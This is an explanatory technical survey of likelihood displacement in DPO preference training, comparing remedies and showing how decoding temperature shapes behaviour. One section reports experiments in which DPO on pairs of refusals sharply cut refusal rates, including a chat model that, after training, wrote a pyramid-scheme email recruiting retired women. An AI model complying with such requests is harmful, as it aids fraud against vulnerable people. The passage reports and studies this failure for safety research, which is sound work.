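*Gradient-Gated DPO*, a preprint from May 2026, proposes weakening the push on very unlikely dispreferred responses. It also measures ordinary DPO on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH). The average log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred responses and by 26.35 for dispreferred ones, while the log-probability of the most likely output rose by 5.85. This made the typical preferred response about 150,000 times less likely and the most likely output about 350 times more likely.

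These changes in log-probability need not balance, because they do not measure how much probability moves. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability below $10^{-56}$, so reducing it to zero frees almost no probability for other outputs. The tracked responses are better understood as samples from regions of text. When preferred, dispreferred and unrelated responses all fall by many log units, those regions as a whole have likely lost probability to other outputs.

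The size of the effect varied widely. The table shows the changes in average log-probability for three of the paper's models trained on HH-RLHF.

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | +4.21 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | +0.82 |

The paper concludes that a model's size alone does not determine how much squeezing occurs. The last column suggests a further reason for caution, because LLaMA-7B hardly lost any preferred likelihood but also hardly learned to separate the pairs. Its run is therefore weak evidence of how stronger training would affect it. Qwen1.5-7B lost more preferred likelihood than Pythia-410M relative to the growth in the gap. LLaMA-7B's preferred responses gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

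### Benign and catastrophic displacement

When the preferred response becomes less likely, the effect on users depends only on which responses gain probability. The shift can be harmless or catastrophic depending on what those responses mean, so someone has to read or classify them.

The single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues use one-token answers, which makes it easy to see where the probability goes. Training models to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved much of the probability to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. By contrast, the shift from "No" to forms of "yes" in OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B was catastrophic because it reversed the answer's meaning. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" likewise made "Maybe", "No" and "Never" more likely.

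Displacement can also change from one kind to the other within a run. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40. After 25 steps, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space in front. After 100 steps, this token and its capitalised form had each gained at least 0.40. An evaluation at the end of training would have missed the brief catastrophic phase in which "Yes" became more likely.

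The falls in the preferred token's probability reported earlier could begin at any point in training, because Razin and colleagues compared any two points. The same record shows that, with "Yes" preferred to "No", OLMo-1B's probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 within five steps and was still 0.18 above its starting value when the run ended after 100. DPO, not SFT, had therefore raised the probability to 0.96 before it fell to 0.27.

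### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues found a more consequential case when they trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They kept 435 of the 450 prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing refusals, and used 85 per cent of those for training. Each model generated two responses per prompt at temperature 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, the researchers used a reward model to pick the preferred response.

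The models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70 per cent of pairs. After one epoch of DPO, both models refused much less often on the training prompts, and refusals fell similarly on the test prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Change in preferred log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
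| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

Razin and colleagues measured the refusal rates on responses of at most 512 new tokens, sampled at temperature 0.7 without top-k or nucleus sampling, which both exclude unlikely tokens. The rates therefore do not measure how often either model would refuse under greedy decoding.

In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had twice declined, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After DPO trained it to prefer one refusal to the other, it wrote the email. A general preference for helpfulness in the training data could not explain the change, because refusals were always ranked above compliance.

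The training settings may partly explain the size of the drop. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the largest at which the loss still fell after one epoch and ten times the rate in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. The datasets were also small, with an unusually high share of near-identical pairs. The experiment shows that preference training can have the opposite of its intended effect, but ordinary safety training mixes in other data and may not behave this way.

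The fall in likelihood alone does not explain the harm. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by the length-normalised CHES score, refusal rates rose even though the log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell by 45.7 in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so one wording can become much less likely while refusals as a whole become more common.

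Squeezing is at best a partial explanation for the drop in refusals. The pairs were on-policy, so the effect should be weakest, yet the models moved away from their most common kind of answer. The guarantee about the most likely token allows this, because pushing down that token itself moves probability to other tokens, but it doesn't predict that compliance will gain. Razin and colleagues' account, in which subtracting one refusal from another leaves a direction unrelated to refusing, fits the outcome more directly.

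### The entropy account

A third account starts from what the preference data teach. It uses entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over a distribution's outputs, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, describe the change from the reference model to the trained model by a distribution of its own, the Differential Information Distribution (DID):

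$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

The DID gives the most weight to the responses whose probability grew by the largest factor. For example, if training made safe answers more likely and changed little else, it would favour safe answers.

Won and colleagues claim that the entropy of this distribution indicates how the model changed. If it is lower than the reference model's, they expect training to have reinforced the reference model's most likely responses. If it is higher, they expect smoothing, in which probability spreads from those responses to a wider range. They suggest that preferences for good general answers have high entropy because they combine many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety. Preferred responses are often among the reference model's most likely, so smoothing lowers their likelihood. On this view, displacement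 is part of learning such preferences rather than a defect.

The claim rests on a qualitative argument and does not hold for every update. In the four-token example, the squeezing step sharpens the distribution, lowering the model's entropy from 0.67 to 0.42. But the DID of that step has an entropy of 1.23, well above the reference model's 0.67, which should indicate smoothing according to the claim. Small updates generally cause this problem. If training changes nothing, every ratio in the formula is 1 and the DID is uniform, so its entropy is the highest possible. Won and colleagues exclude responses with almost no probability under the reference model, but excluding token 4 does not change the result here.

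Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, another instruction-following dataset. To estimate the entropy of the preferences, they fitted a model to the labels without using a reference model. Across four values of $\beta$, the estimates ranged from 464 to 696 nats on UltraFeedback, where the reference model's entropy was about 374, and from 694 to 882 nats on Magpie-Pro, where it was about 418. The preferred responses lost likelihood under DPO on both datasets, as the account predicts.

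These figures describe the estimated preferences, not the DPO-trained model's output, so they do not directly show that DPO flattened the model's output distribution. They also sum entropy over whole responses, so they are sensitive to length. A separate experiment estimated the DID from models trained with DPO. In theory the two estimates should agree once training has converged, but on Magpie-Pro the second set had entropies of only 236 to 426 nats. If the reference model was the same, three of these four values are below its entropy, which would point to reinforcement. Won and colleagues mark the lowest value as a possible outlier.

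They also built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the preferred response's likelihood without raising the dispreferred one's. Its DID had lower entropy than those of most DPO runs. Trained on Magpie-Pro, it scored 19.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, while the DPO runs scored between 18.5 and 23.4. Its rating on WildBench, a similar test, was lower than that of every DPO run, but it did better than DPO on a set of eight question-answering benchmarks. This suggests that raising the preferred response's likelihood in this way can reduce chat quality somewhat and help with factual questions. The results do not establish that entropy is the reason, because DPO-PG also changes the training updates in other ways.

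### Measurements that would separate the accounts

Squeezing and smoothing both lower the preferred response's likelihood, but squeezing lowers the probability of preferred tokens that were less likely than another token from the start, while smoothing lowers the probability of those near the peak of the distribution. One could therefore distinguish the two by splitting the tokens of the preferred responses according to whether each was the reference model's top choice in its context. If squeezing is responsible, the top choices should gain probability and the rest should lose it, whereas if smoothing is responsible, the losses should be mainly among the top choices.

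A second test would be the entropy of the next-token predictions, which should fall under squeezing and rise under smoothing. The rise in Ren and Sutherland's greedy score favours squeezing, but they measured it only along the preferred responses, and mostly in small models. The result could differ on text that the trained model generates itself. DPO might sharpen the predictions within an answer while spreading probability over more ways to begin one, in which case each account would be right about part of the process.

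Researchers could test these explanations by changing the training data. To test squeezing, they could replace likely dispreferred responses with unlikely ones of similar quality and length, while keeping the preferred responses and the labelling criterion fixed. If squeezing is the cause, the most likely outputs should then gain more probability. To test the entropy account, they could label the same pool of responses once for factual accuracy alone and once for several qualities together, matching the two sets of pairs for length and initial likelihood. If the entropy account is right, the mixed criteria should produce more smoothing, whereas squeezing gives no reason to expect a difference.

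## Training changes that hold up the preferred response's likelihood

The DPO loss does not change when the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities move by the same amount. Most remedies for displacement alter the loss to penalise such a change, while others keep the loss and alter the preference pairs. Let $u_w$ and $u_l$ be the changes in the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta\,[u_w - u_l])$.

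### Adding a term to the loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u_w - u_l - \lambda \max(0, -u_w)\big]\Big).$$

The developer sets the penalty's strength $\lambda$. In the example pair with $\beta = 0.1$, training moved the log-probabilities to −97 and −103, so $u_w$ is 3, the penalty is zero and the DPO-Positive loss is 0.37, the same as the DPO loss. Subtracting 20 from both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss at 0.37 but raises the DPO-Positive loss to 7.7 if $\lambda$ is 5.

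The penalty discourages the preferred response's log-probability from falling but does not prevent it. When $u_w$ is negative, the expression in square brackets equals $(1 + \lambda)\,u_w - u_l$, so the loss still approaches zero if the dispreferred response's log-probability falls far enough. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss is only 0.007 when the preferred log-probability falls by 10 and the dispreferred one falls by 110.

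Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, put a separate likelihood term beside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\ell_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the DPO loss. Because the SFT term is outside the sigmoid, it keeps pushing the preferred response's likelihood up however wide the margin becomes. It does so even when the response is already more likely than it was at the start of training, whereas the penalty in DPO-Positive is then zero.

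The regulariser of Im and colleagues protects the pair's combined probability instead. Let $\bar\pi(y) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. They add

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

to a length-normalised DPO loss and call the result N-DPO. If both means start at 0.5 and move to 0.6 and 0.4, the added term is zero. If they move to 0.45 and 0.35, it is $0.05\lambda$. The model can therefore learn the preference at no extra cost, provided the preferred response gains what the dispreferred one loses.

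Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each loss. Each cell in the table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, followed in brackets by the average change, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
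| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

DPO-Positive improved the benchmark average of every model but lost all of DPO's gain in chat quality. The likelihood term did even worse on two of the three models. The likelihood term also hurt the margin. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Llama's length-normalised reward accuracy was 74.7 per cent with DPO, 61.9 with DPO-Positive and 37.7 with the likelihood term. An accuracy below 50 per cent means that the dispreferred response usually gained more per token than the preferred one.

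The likelihood term may do part of its damage by training the model to imitate worse text. UltraFeedback's responses come from many language models, and a model that already writes better than some of them has little to gain by copying their text. Ettinger and colleagues similarly found that further SFT degraded Olmo 3 Think. This explanation fits Llama better than OLMo-7B-SFT, a much weaker chat model that the likelihood term also harmed. A poor choice of settings may therefore have contributed too.

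N-DPO had the highest chat score for all three models. On Llama, the likelihood of the preferred responses stayed roughly the same throughout training, and reward accuracy rose to 77.2 per cent. The relative gain in chat score over DPO was 15 per cent on Llama, although the figure in the abstract is more than 20 per cent. Length normalisation accounts for only some of the improvement, since performance on AlpacaEval dropped when Im and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero.

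### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_w - k\,u_l]\big).$$

They prove that this involves a trade-off between the preferred response's likelihood and the margin. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Starting from the reference model, one small step with DPO-Shift differs from a DPO step by

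$$C\,(1-k)\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

in the preferred log-probability and by

$$C\,(1-k)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

in the gap. If the gradients point in similar directions, the first expression is positive, so the preferred response does better than under DPO. The second is negative whenever $\|g_l\|^2$ exceeds $g_w \cdot g_l$, so the gap grows less. Both effects are proportional to $1 - k$. The table applies the formulas to the pair with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, in units of $C$.

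| $k$ | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.00 | −4.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.80 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

With $k = 0.5$, even the dispreferred response gains probability. Yang and colleagues checked the signs of the two expressions on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. The first was positive for 71.4 per cent of pairs and the second negative for 81.7 per cent, so the trade-off applies to most but not all pairs.

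The formulas describe a single step, but over a whole run a small departure from $k = 1$ can matter more than the table suggests. Subtracting $c$ from both log-probabilities changes the expression in square brackets by $-(1-k)\,c$. Lowering both by the same amount therefore raises the loss when $k$ is below 1 and lowers it when $k$ is above 1. Two runs on Llama 3-8B are consistent with this. With $k = 0.99$, the likelihoods of held-out preferred responses were visibly higher than under DPO, while the reward margins hardly changed. With $k = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

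When $k$ was fixed at values from 0.5 to 0.95, smaller values raised the likelihood of the preferred responses and lowered reward accuracy. At $k = 0.95$, the perplexity of held-out preferred responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the typical token had a probability of about 22 per cent instead of 5. Yang and colleagues present this as a sign of a better model, but lower perplexity is the same gain in likelihood on another scale, not separate evidence about generated text.

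Their scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions marked out of 10 by a judge model, show no such gap. DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3-8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2-7B. DPO-Shift with $k = 0.95$ scored 6.44 and 6.88, so the large change in perplexity brought no improvement with either model. The best fixed setting for Llama was 0.9, which scored 6.74, while 0.5 scored 6.12. No fixed setting beat DPO on Qwen, though raising $k$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04. Most of these differences are small enough that another training run could reverse them.

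DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO when $k$ was close to 1. However, the judge in that test saw the dataset's preferred answer and had to consider how closely each response matched it. This criterion favours a method that makes preferred answers more likely, whatever the quality of its other responses.

**Gating.** DPO-Shift weakens the downward push equally for every pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens it only for dispreferred responses that are already unlikely, where the squeezing effect should be strongest. It replaces $k$ with a gate that depends on the current model:

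$$g = \sigma\big(50\,[\bar\pi_\theta(y_l) - 0.10]\big).$$

If the dispreferred response's mean token probability is 0.15, the gate is 0.92 and training proceeds almost as in DPO. The gate falls to 0.5 at a mean probability of 0.10 and to 0.08 at 0.05. Training treats the gate as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradients don't push the model to change the gate. Another version replaces the mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which detects a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely response.

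The gate also keeps a pair influential for longer. A drop in the dispreferred response's likelihood adds less to the gated margin, so the sigmoid flattens later and the upward push on the preferred response's likelihood lasts longer.

The next table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. Besides DPO-Shift, it includes IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO, which trains the implicit rewards towards set values.

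| Loss | Log-probability gap | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift barely helped in this run, and its gap was slightly larger than DPO's, so the results do not show the trade-off that Yang and colleagues found. The model was much smaller than theirs and was trained for five or six epochs instead of one, which may explain the difference.

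Every loss that protected the preferred responses also produced a gap little more than half as large as DPO's, and a DPO run stopped early, at a gap of 8.5, might also have lost less likelihood. Comparing gating with IPO is more informative because both produced the same gap. With gating, the preferred responses ended 2.1 log units higher and unrelated responses lost far less likelihood.

Gating raised the preferred likelihood in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. After longer SFT on Pythia-410M, the gate hardly activated at a threshold of 0.03, and the preferred log-probability fell by 5.42. There is little evidence about the quality of the generated text. Judge models preferred the gated models' responses in 52.0 to 68.7 per cent of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, the standard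 error would be about nine points, so the lower rates could easily reflect no real preference.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty, but other measures of distance from the reference model can take its place. An $f$-divergence averages a function $f(t)$ over responses drawn from the reference model, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability ratio for a response. The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. With $f'$ for the derivative of $f$, the general loss is

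$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* sets two conditions on $f$. Its derivative must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. This ensures that the best model gives every response nonzero probability, which the derivation of the loss requires. $f$ must also reach its minimum at $t = 1$ or above.

The second condition is needed because the same loss also follows from a faulty objective that penalises changes only for responses in the dataset. Suppose $f$ has its minimum at $c \leq 1$ and some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset. The best model under the faulty objective then gives each response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, $c = 1/e$, so these responses keep at most 37 per cent of their reference probability.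 The proof shows that the second condition is necessary to avoid displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

The paper's own choice is $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is not convex but meets both conditions. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_w e^{-u_w} - u_l e^{-u_l}]\big).$$

The factor $e^{-u}$ acts as a separate beta for each response and grows as the response becomes less likely. If the preferred response loses half its probability, its implicit reward is $-1.39\beta$, compared with $-0.69\beta$ under DPO.

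The same factor applies to the dispreferred response, so a pair can stop influencing training much sooner than under DPO. With $\beta = 0.01$, if the dispreferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the preferred response's stays the same, the margin is 0.05 under DPO and 7.4 under SquaredPO. Some of the protection may therefore come from smaller changes overall.

The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for up to four epochs. Preferred responses still lost likelihood under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that were less likely after the first epoch, 99.63 per cent kept losing likelihood in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. The win rates below compare each model's summaries with those of the starting model.

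| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but its summaries were at best slightly better than the starting model's. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO also scored nearly the same on general chat tests, with 29.2 and 29.6 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 7.92 and 7.93 on MT-Bench. The training settings were standard for DPO, so tuning them might improve SquaredPO's results.

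### Changing the pairs

In a refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores preserved refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Their theory confirms that an SFT term counteracts displacement, so its weaker result than filtering suggests that falling likelihood was only part of the problem. The term makes the recorded refusal more likely, but the model still learns from the difference between two refusals. Filtering removes most such pairs, leaving mainly contrasts between refusing and complying. It also discarded 95 per cent of the data, and a dataset with few clear contrasts would leave little to train on. The scores depend on the model, so developers have to recompute them for each one.

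Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, uses the difference $M$ between the two responses' ratings to choose the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} & \text{if } M \ge \tau, \\ -\,\ell_\theta(y_w)/|y_w| & \text{if } M < \tau. \end{cases}$$

Setting the threshold $\tau$ to 0.5 assigns 7,387 of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs to SFT. Training begins with DPO on the clearer pairs, followed by SFT on the preferred responses from the others. Pang and colleagues report higher scores than DPO on three chat benchmarks, with the clearest gains on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. They attribute some of this to SFT counteracting DPO's tendency towards long answers, so the benefit need not come from preventing displacement. Ratings are also an imperfect guide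 to similarity, because two very different answers can receive the same rating.

**The temperature of on-policy pairs.** Developers who sample both responses from their own model must choose a sampling temperature, which affects how often the two responses differ and how unlikely the dispreferred one can be. The table shows both effects for two independent draws of one token, where the model gives the four possible tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01.

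| Sampling temperature | Chance that the two tokens differ | Chance that a draw gives the rarest token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.015% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 61% | 6% |

A low sampling temperature keeps rare tokens out of the dispreferred response, which should limit squeezing. But it also makes the two responses more alike, and similar pairs caused the most displacement in the CHES experiments. A high temperature increases the contrast but also produces more rare tokens, so theory alone doesn't show that either choice is safe.

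Temperature also affects the KL argument that training lowers the average log-probability of the two responses in an on-policy pair. The argument holds only if the responses were sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, they follow a sharper distribution, and training can raise the average by up to the KL divergence between that distribution and the reference model's, which is 0.13 nats in the four-token example. This limit applies to the average of both responses and doesn't predict how the preferred response's log-probability will change.

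Even at temperature 1, most of the on-policy pairs in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment contained two refusals. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* draws several responses and pairs the best with the worst, which can add contrast without raising the temperature. To isolate the effect of temperature, an experiment would have to vary it while keeping the prompts, labelling rule and number of pairs fixed.

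### Whether a higher likelihood is better

All these methods treat a fall in the preferred response's likelihood as something to prevent. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) challenged this premise early on in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found that a higher likelihood for the better responses or a wider margin did not reliably improve performance and could harm it. A higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one tended to make outputs more diverse and helped the model with unfamiliar prompts, although too much diversity also harmed performance.

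Won and colleagues later found a similar division with DPO-PG, their variant that raises the preferred response's likelihood. When trained on Magpie-G27, another instruction-following dataset, DPO-PG scored 24.0 per cent on Arena-Hard, while four DPO runs scored between 25.4 and 30.0. Its WildBench rating was 1130, compared with 1137 to 1149 for DPO. But it did better than DPO on question-answering benchmarks. Experiments with Gemma-2-9b showed the same pattern.

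Im and colleagues' results for DPO-Positive agree with this, although they come from other models and another dataset. DPO-Positive had a higher benchmark average but a lower chat score than DPO on all three models. In the same study, however, N-DPO on Llama improved both the chat score and the benchmark average while also keeping the preferred responses about as likely as before. A method can therefore keep the likelihood stable without lowering chat quality, and how it keeps the likelihood stable seems to matter.

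Razin and colleagues' distinction between benign and catastrophic displacement suggests that likelihood alone predicts so little because which responses gain the lost probability matters more than how much is lost. In their refusal experiment, Gemma's preferred responses became far less likely with or without filtering, but refusals became rarer only without it. A rule that rejected any model whose preferred responses had become less likely would have rejected both versions.

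This may also explain the difference between factual and open-ended tasks. A factual question often has one right answer and few ways to word it, so if training makes the preferred answer less likely, there is a good chance that a wrong answer becomes more likely. A request for advice or a story has a huge number of good responses, so the preferred one can become much less likely even while the total probability of good responses rises.

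## How greedy decoding and temperature turn probabilities into behaviour

Users see generated text, not probabilities, and the same model can behave very differently under greedy decoding and under sampling. A prompt with a one-word answer shows why. Suppose that two tokens, one wanted and one unwanted, have nearly all the probability, and let $d$ be the wanted token's logit minus the unwanted token's. A softmax over two options depends only on the difference between their logits, so at temperature $T$ the rate of the wanted token is

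$$\sigma(d/T).$$

If the wanted token is the preferred response in a DPO pair and the unwanted token is the dispreferred one, $d$ is the log-probability gap between them. After training, the rate is $\sigma\big((\text{gap}_{\text{ref}} + \text{margin}/\beta)/T\big)$. The table gives the rate for three values of $d$.

| Decoding | $d = -2$ | $d = -0.5$ | $d = +0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
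| $T = 0.5$ | 1.8% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| $T = 1$ | 11.9% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| $T = 2$ | 26.9% | 43.8% | 56.2% |

Greedy decoding depends only on the sign of $d$. If training raises $d$ from −2 to −0.5, the wanted token becomes three times as common at $T = 1$, but greedy decoding still never picks it. A smaller rise, from −0.5 to +0.5, increases the greedy rate from 0 to 100 per cent, but the rate at $T = 1$ only from 37.8 to 62.2 per cent.

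Sampling has no such threshold, but its sensitivity to $d$ also varies. The rate rises fastest at $d = 0$, where its slope is $1/(4T)$, or 50 percentage points per unit of $d$ at $T = 0.5$ and 12.5 at $T = 2$. Far from zero, the same change in $d$ can change the rate more at a higher temperature. When $d$ rises from −8 to −3, the rate reaches only 0.25 per cent at $T = 0.5$, but rises from 1.8 to 18.2 per cent at $T = 2$.

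Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023) derive greedy decoding and temperature sampling from one objective in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*. At each step, sampling at temperature $T$ uses the distribution that maximises the average log-probability of the chosen token plus $T$ times the distribution's entropy. At $T = 0$ the entropy term vanishes, so the most probable token is always chosen, however small its lead.

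The greedy rate over a set of prompts is the share with a positive $d$, so it can change gradually. Suppose the values of $d$ are spread evenly between −4 and 1, and training raises each by 0.5. The greedy rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the average rate at $T = 1$ rises from 26 to 33 per cent, so the two methods roughly agree. If the values are instead spread evenly between −3 and −1, the same training raises the average rate at $T = 1$ from 13 to 20 per cent but leaves the greedy rate at zero.

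### More than two options

With more tokens to choose from, sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 0.5$, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. The next table uses this rule to show the chance of a good response in the earlier example. That example has four one-token responses, of which A and C are good, and three trained models with the same DPO loss.

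| | Greedy | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| Model 1 (A gains) | 100% | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| Model 2 (C gains) | 100% | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| Model 3 (D gains) | 0% | 4% | 19% | 37% |

Under greedy decoding, Model 3 looks no worse than the reference model, because the reference model's most likely response was already D, a bad one. Greedy decoding also doesn't reveal squeezing towards the top output, because the top output stays the same. Model 1 looks perfect under greedy decoding, although A is only slightly more likely than D (0.45 against 0.40). At $T = 1$, it would give users a bad response 43 per cent of the time.

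Lowering the temperature helps Model 2 and harms Model 3 because it favours responses that are already likely, whether they are good or bad. It barely affects Model 1, where a good and a bad response are both among the most likely. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) confirm in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature never changes which option is most likely. As the temperature $T$ grows, the options approach equal probability, so the rates in the table all approach 50 per cent.

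### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

These calculations are exact when a response is a single token. For longer responses, software applies the temperature separately to each token. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes it as a common misconception that this is the same as raising the probabilities of whole responses to the power $1/T$.

Suppose a response can begin with token X, with probability 0.6, or token Y, with probability 0.4. X has ten equally likely continuations, so each full response that starts with X has probability 0.06. Y has only one continuation, so the full response that starts with Y has probability 0.4.

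| Decoding | Each of the ten responses from X | The response from Y |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 6% | 40% |
| $T = 0.5$ on tokens | 6.9% | 30.8% |
| $T = 0.1$ on tokens | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| $T = 0.5$ on whole responses | 1.8% | 81.6% |

The response that starts with Y is by far the likeliest, but greedy decoding never produces it. Greedy decoding picks X, the more probable first token, and so ends up with one of the ten responses that each have probability 0.06. Lowering the token-level temperature to 0.5 also makes the likeliest response rarer, and at 0.1 it is less common than any of the others. Lowering the temperature on whole responses to 0.5 instead doubles its share. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that token-level temperature can change the ranking of responses, which temperature on whole responses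 always preserves.

The exact rule shows what token-level temperature leaves out. Let $h$ be the prompt and the text so far, $v$ a possible next token and $u$ a complete continuation after it. With temperature on whole responses, as *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) sets out, the chance of $v$ is proportional to

$$p(v \mid h)^{1/T} \;\sum_{u} p(u \mid h, v)^{1/T}.$$

Token-level temperature uses only the first factor. At $T = 0.5$, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for X and 1 for Y, so their weights are 0.036 and 0.16. The two kinds of temperature agree only if the sum is the same for every possible next token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes that this is always true of the last token, because nothing follows it. When $T$ is below 1, the sum is larger for tokens whose continuations are concentrated on a few possibilities.

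The sum covers every possible continuation, so computing it directly is infeasible. Karan and Du approximate whole-response temperature by repeatedly revising a draft. Their algorithm picks a random position, regenerates the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' likelihoods. Beam search is a simpler way to look for likely responses. It keeps several partial responses at each step instead of one. With two beams, it would keep both X and Y and find the response with probability 0.40.

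A more likely response is not always better. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B model that summarised Reddit posts. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with a single beam. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

The most likely response may also differ from the model's most common behaviour. If the ten responses from X are refusals in different words and the one from Y complies, the model refuses 60 per cent of the time at $T = 1$. Greedy decoding misses the most likely response but still produces a refusal, which is the more common behaviour. A whole-response temperature of 0.5 would cut refusals to 18 per cent.

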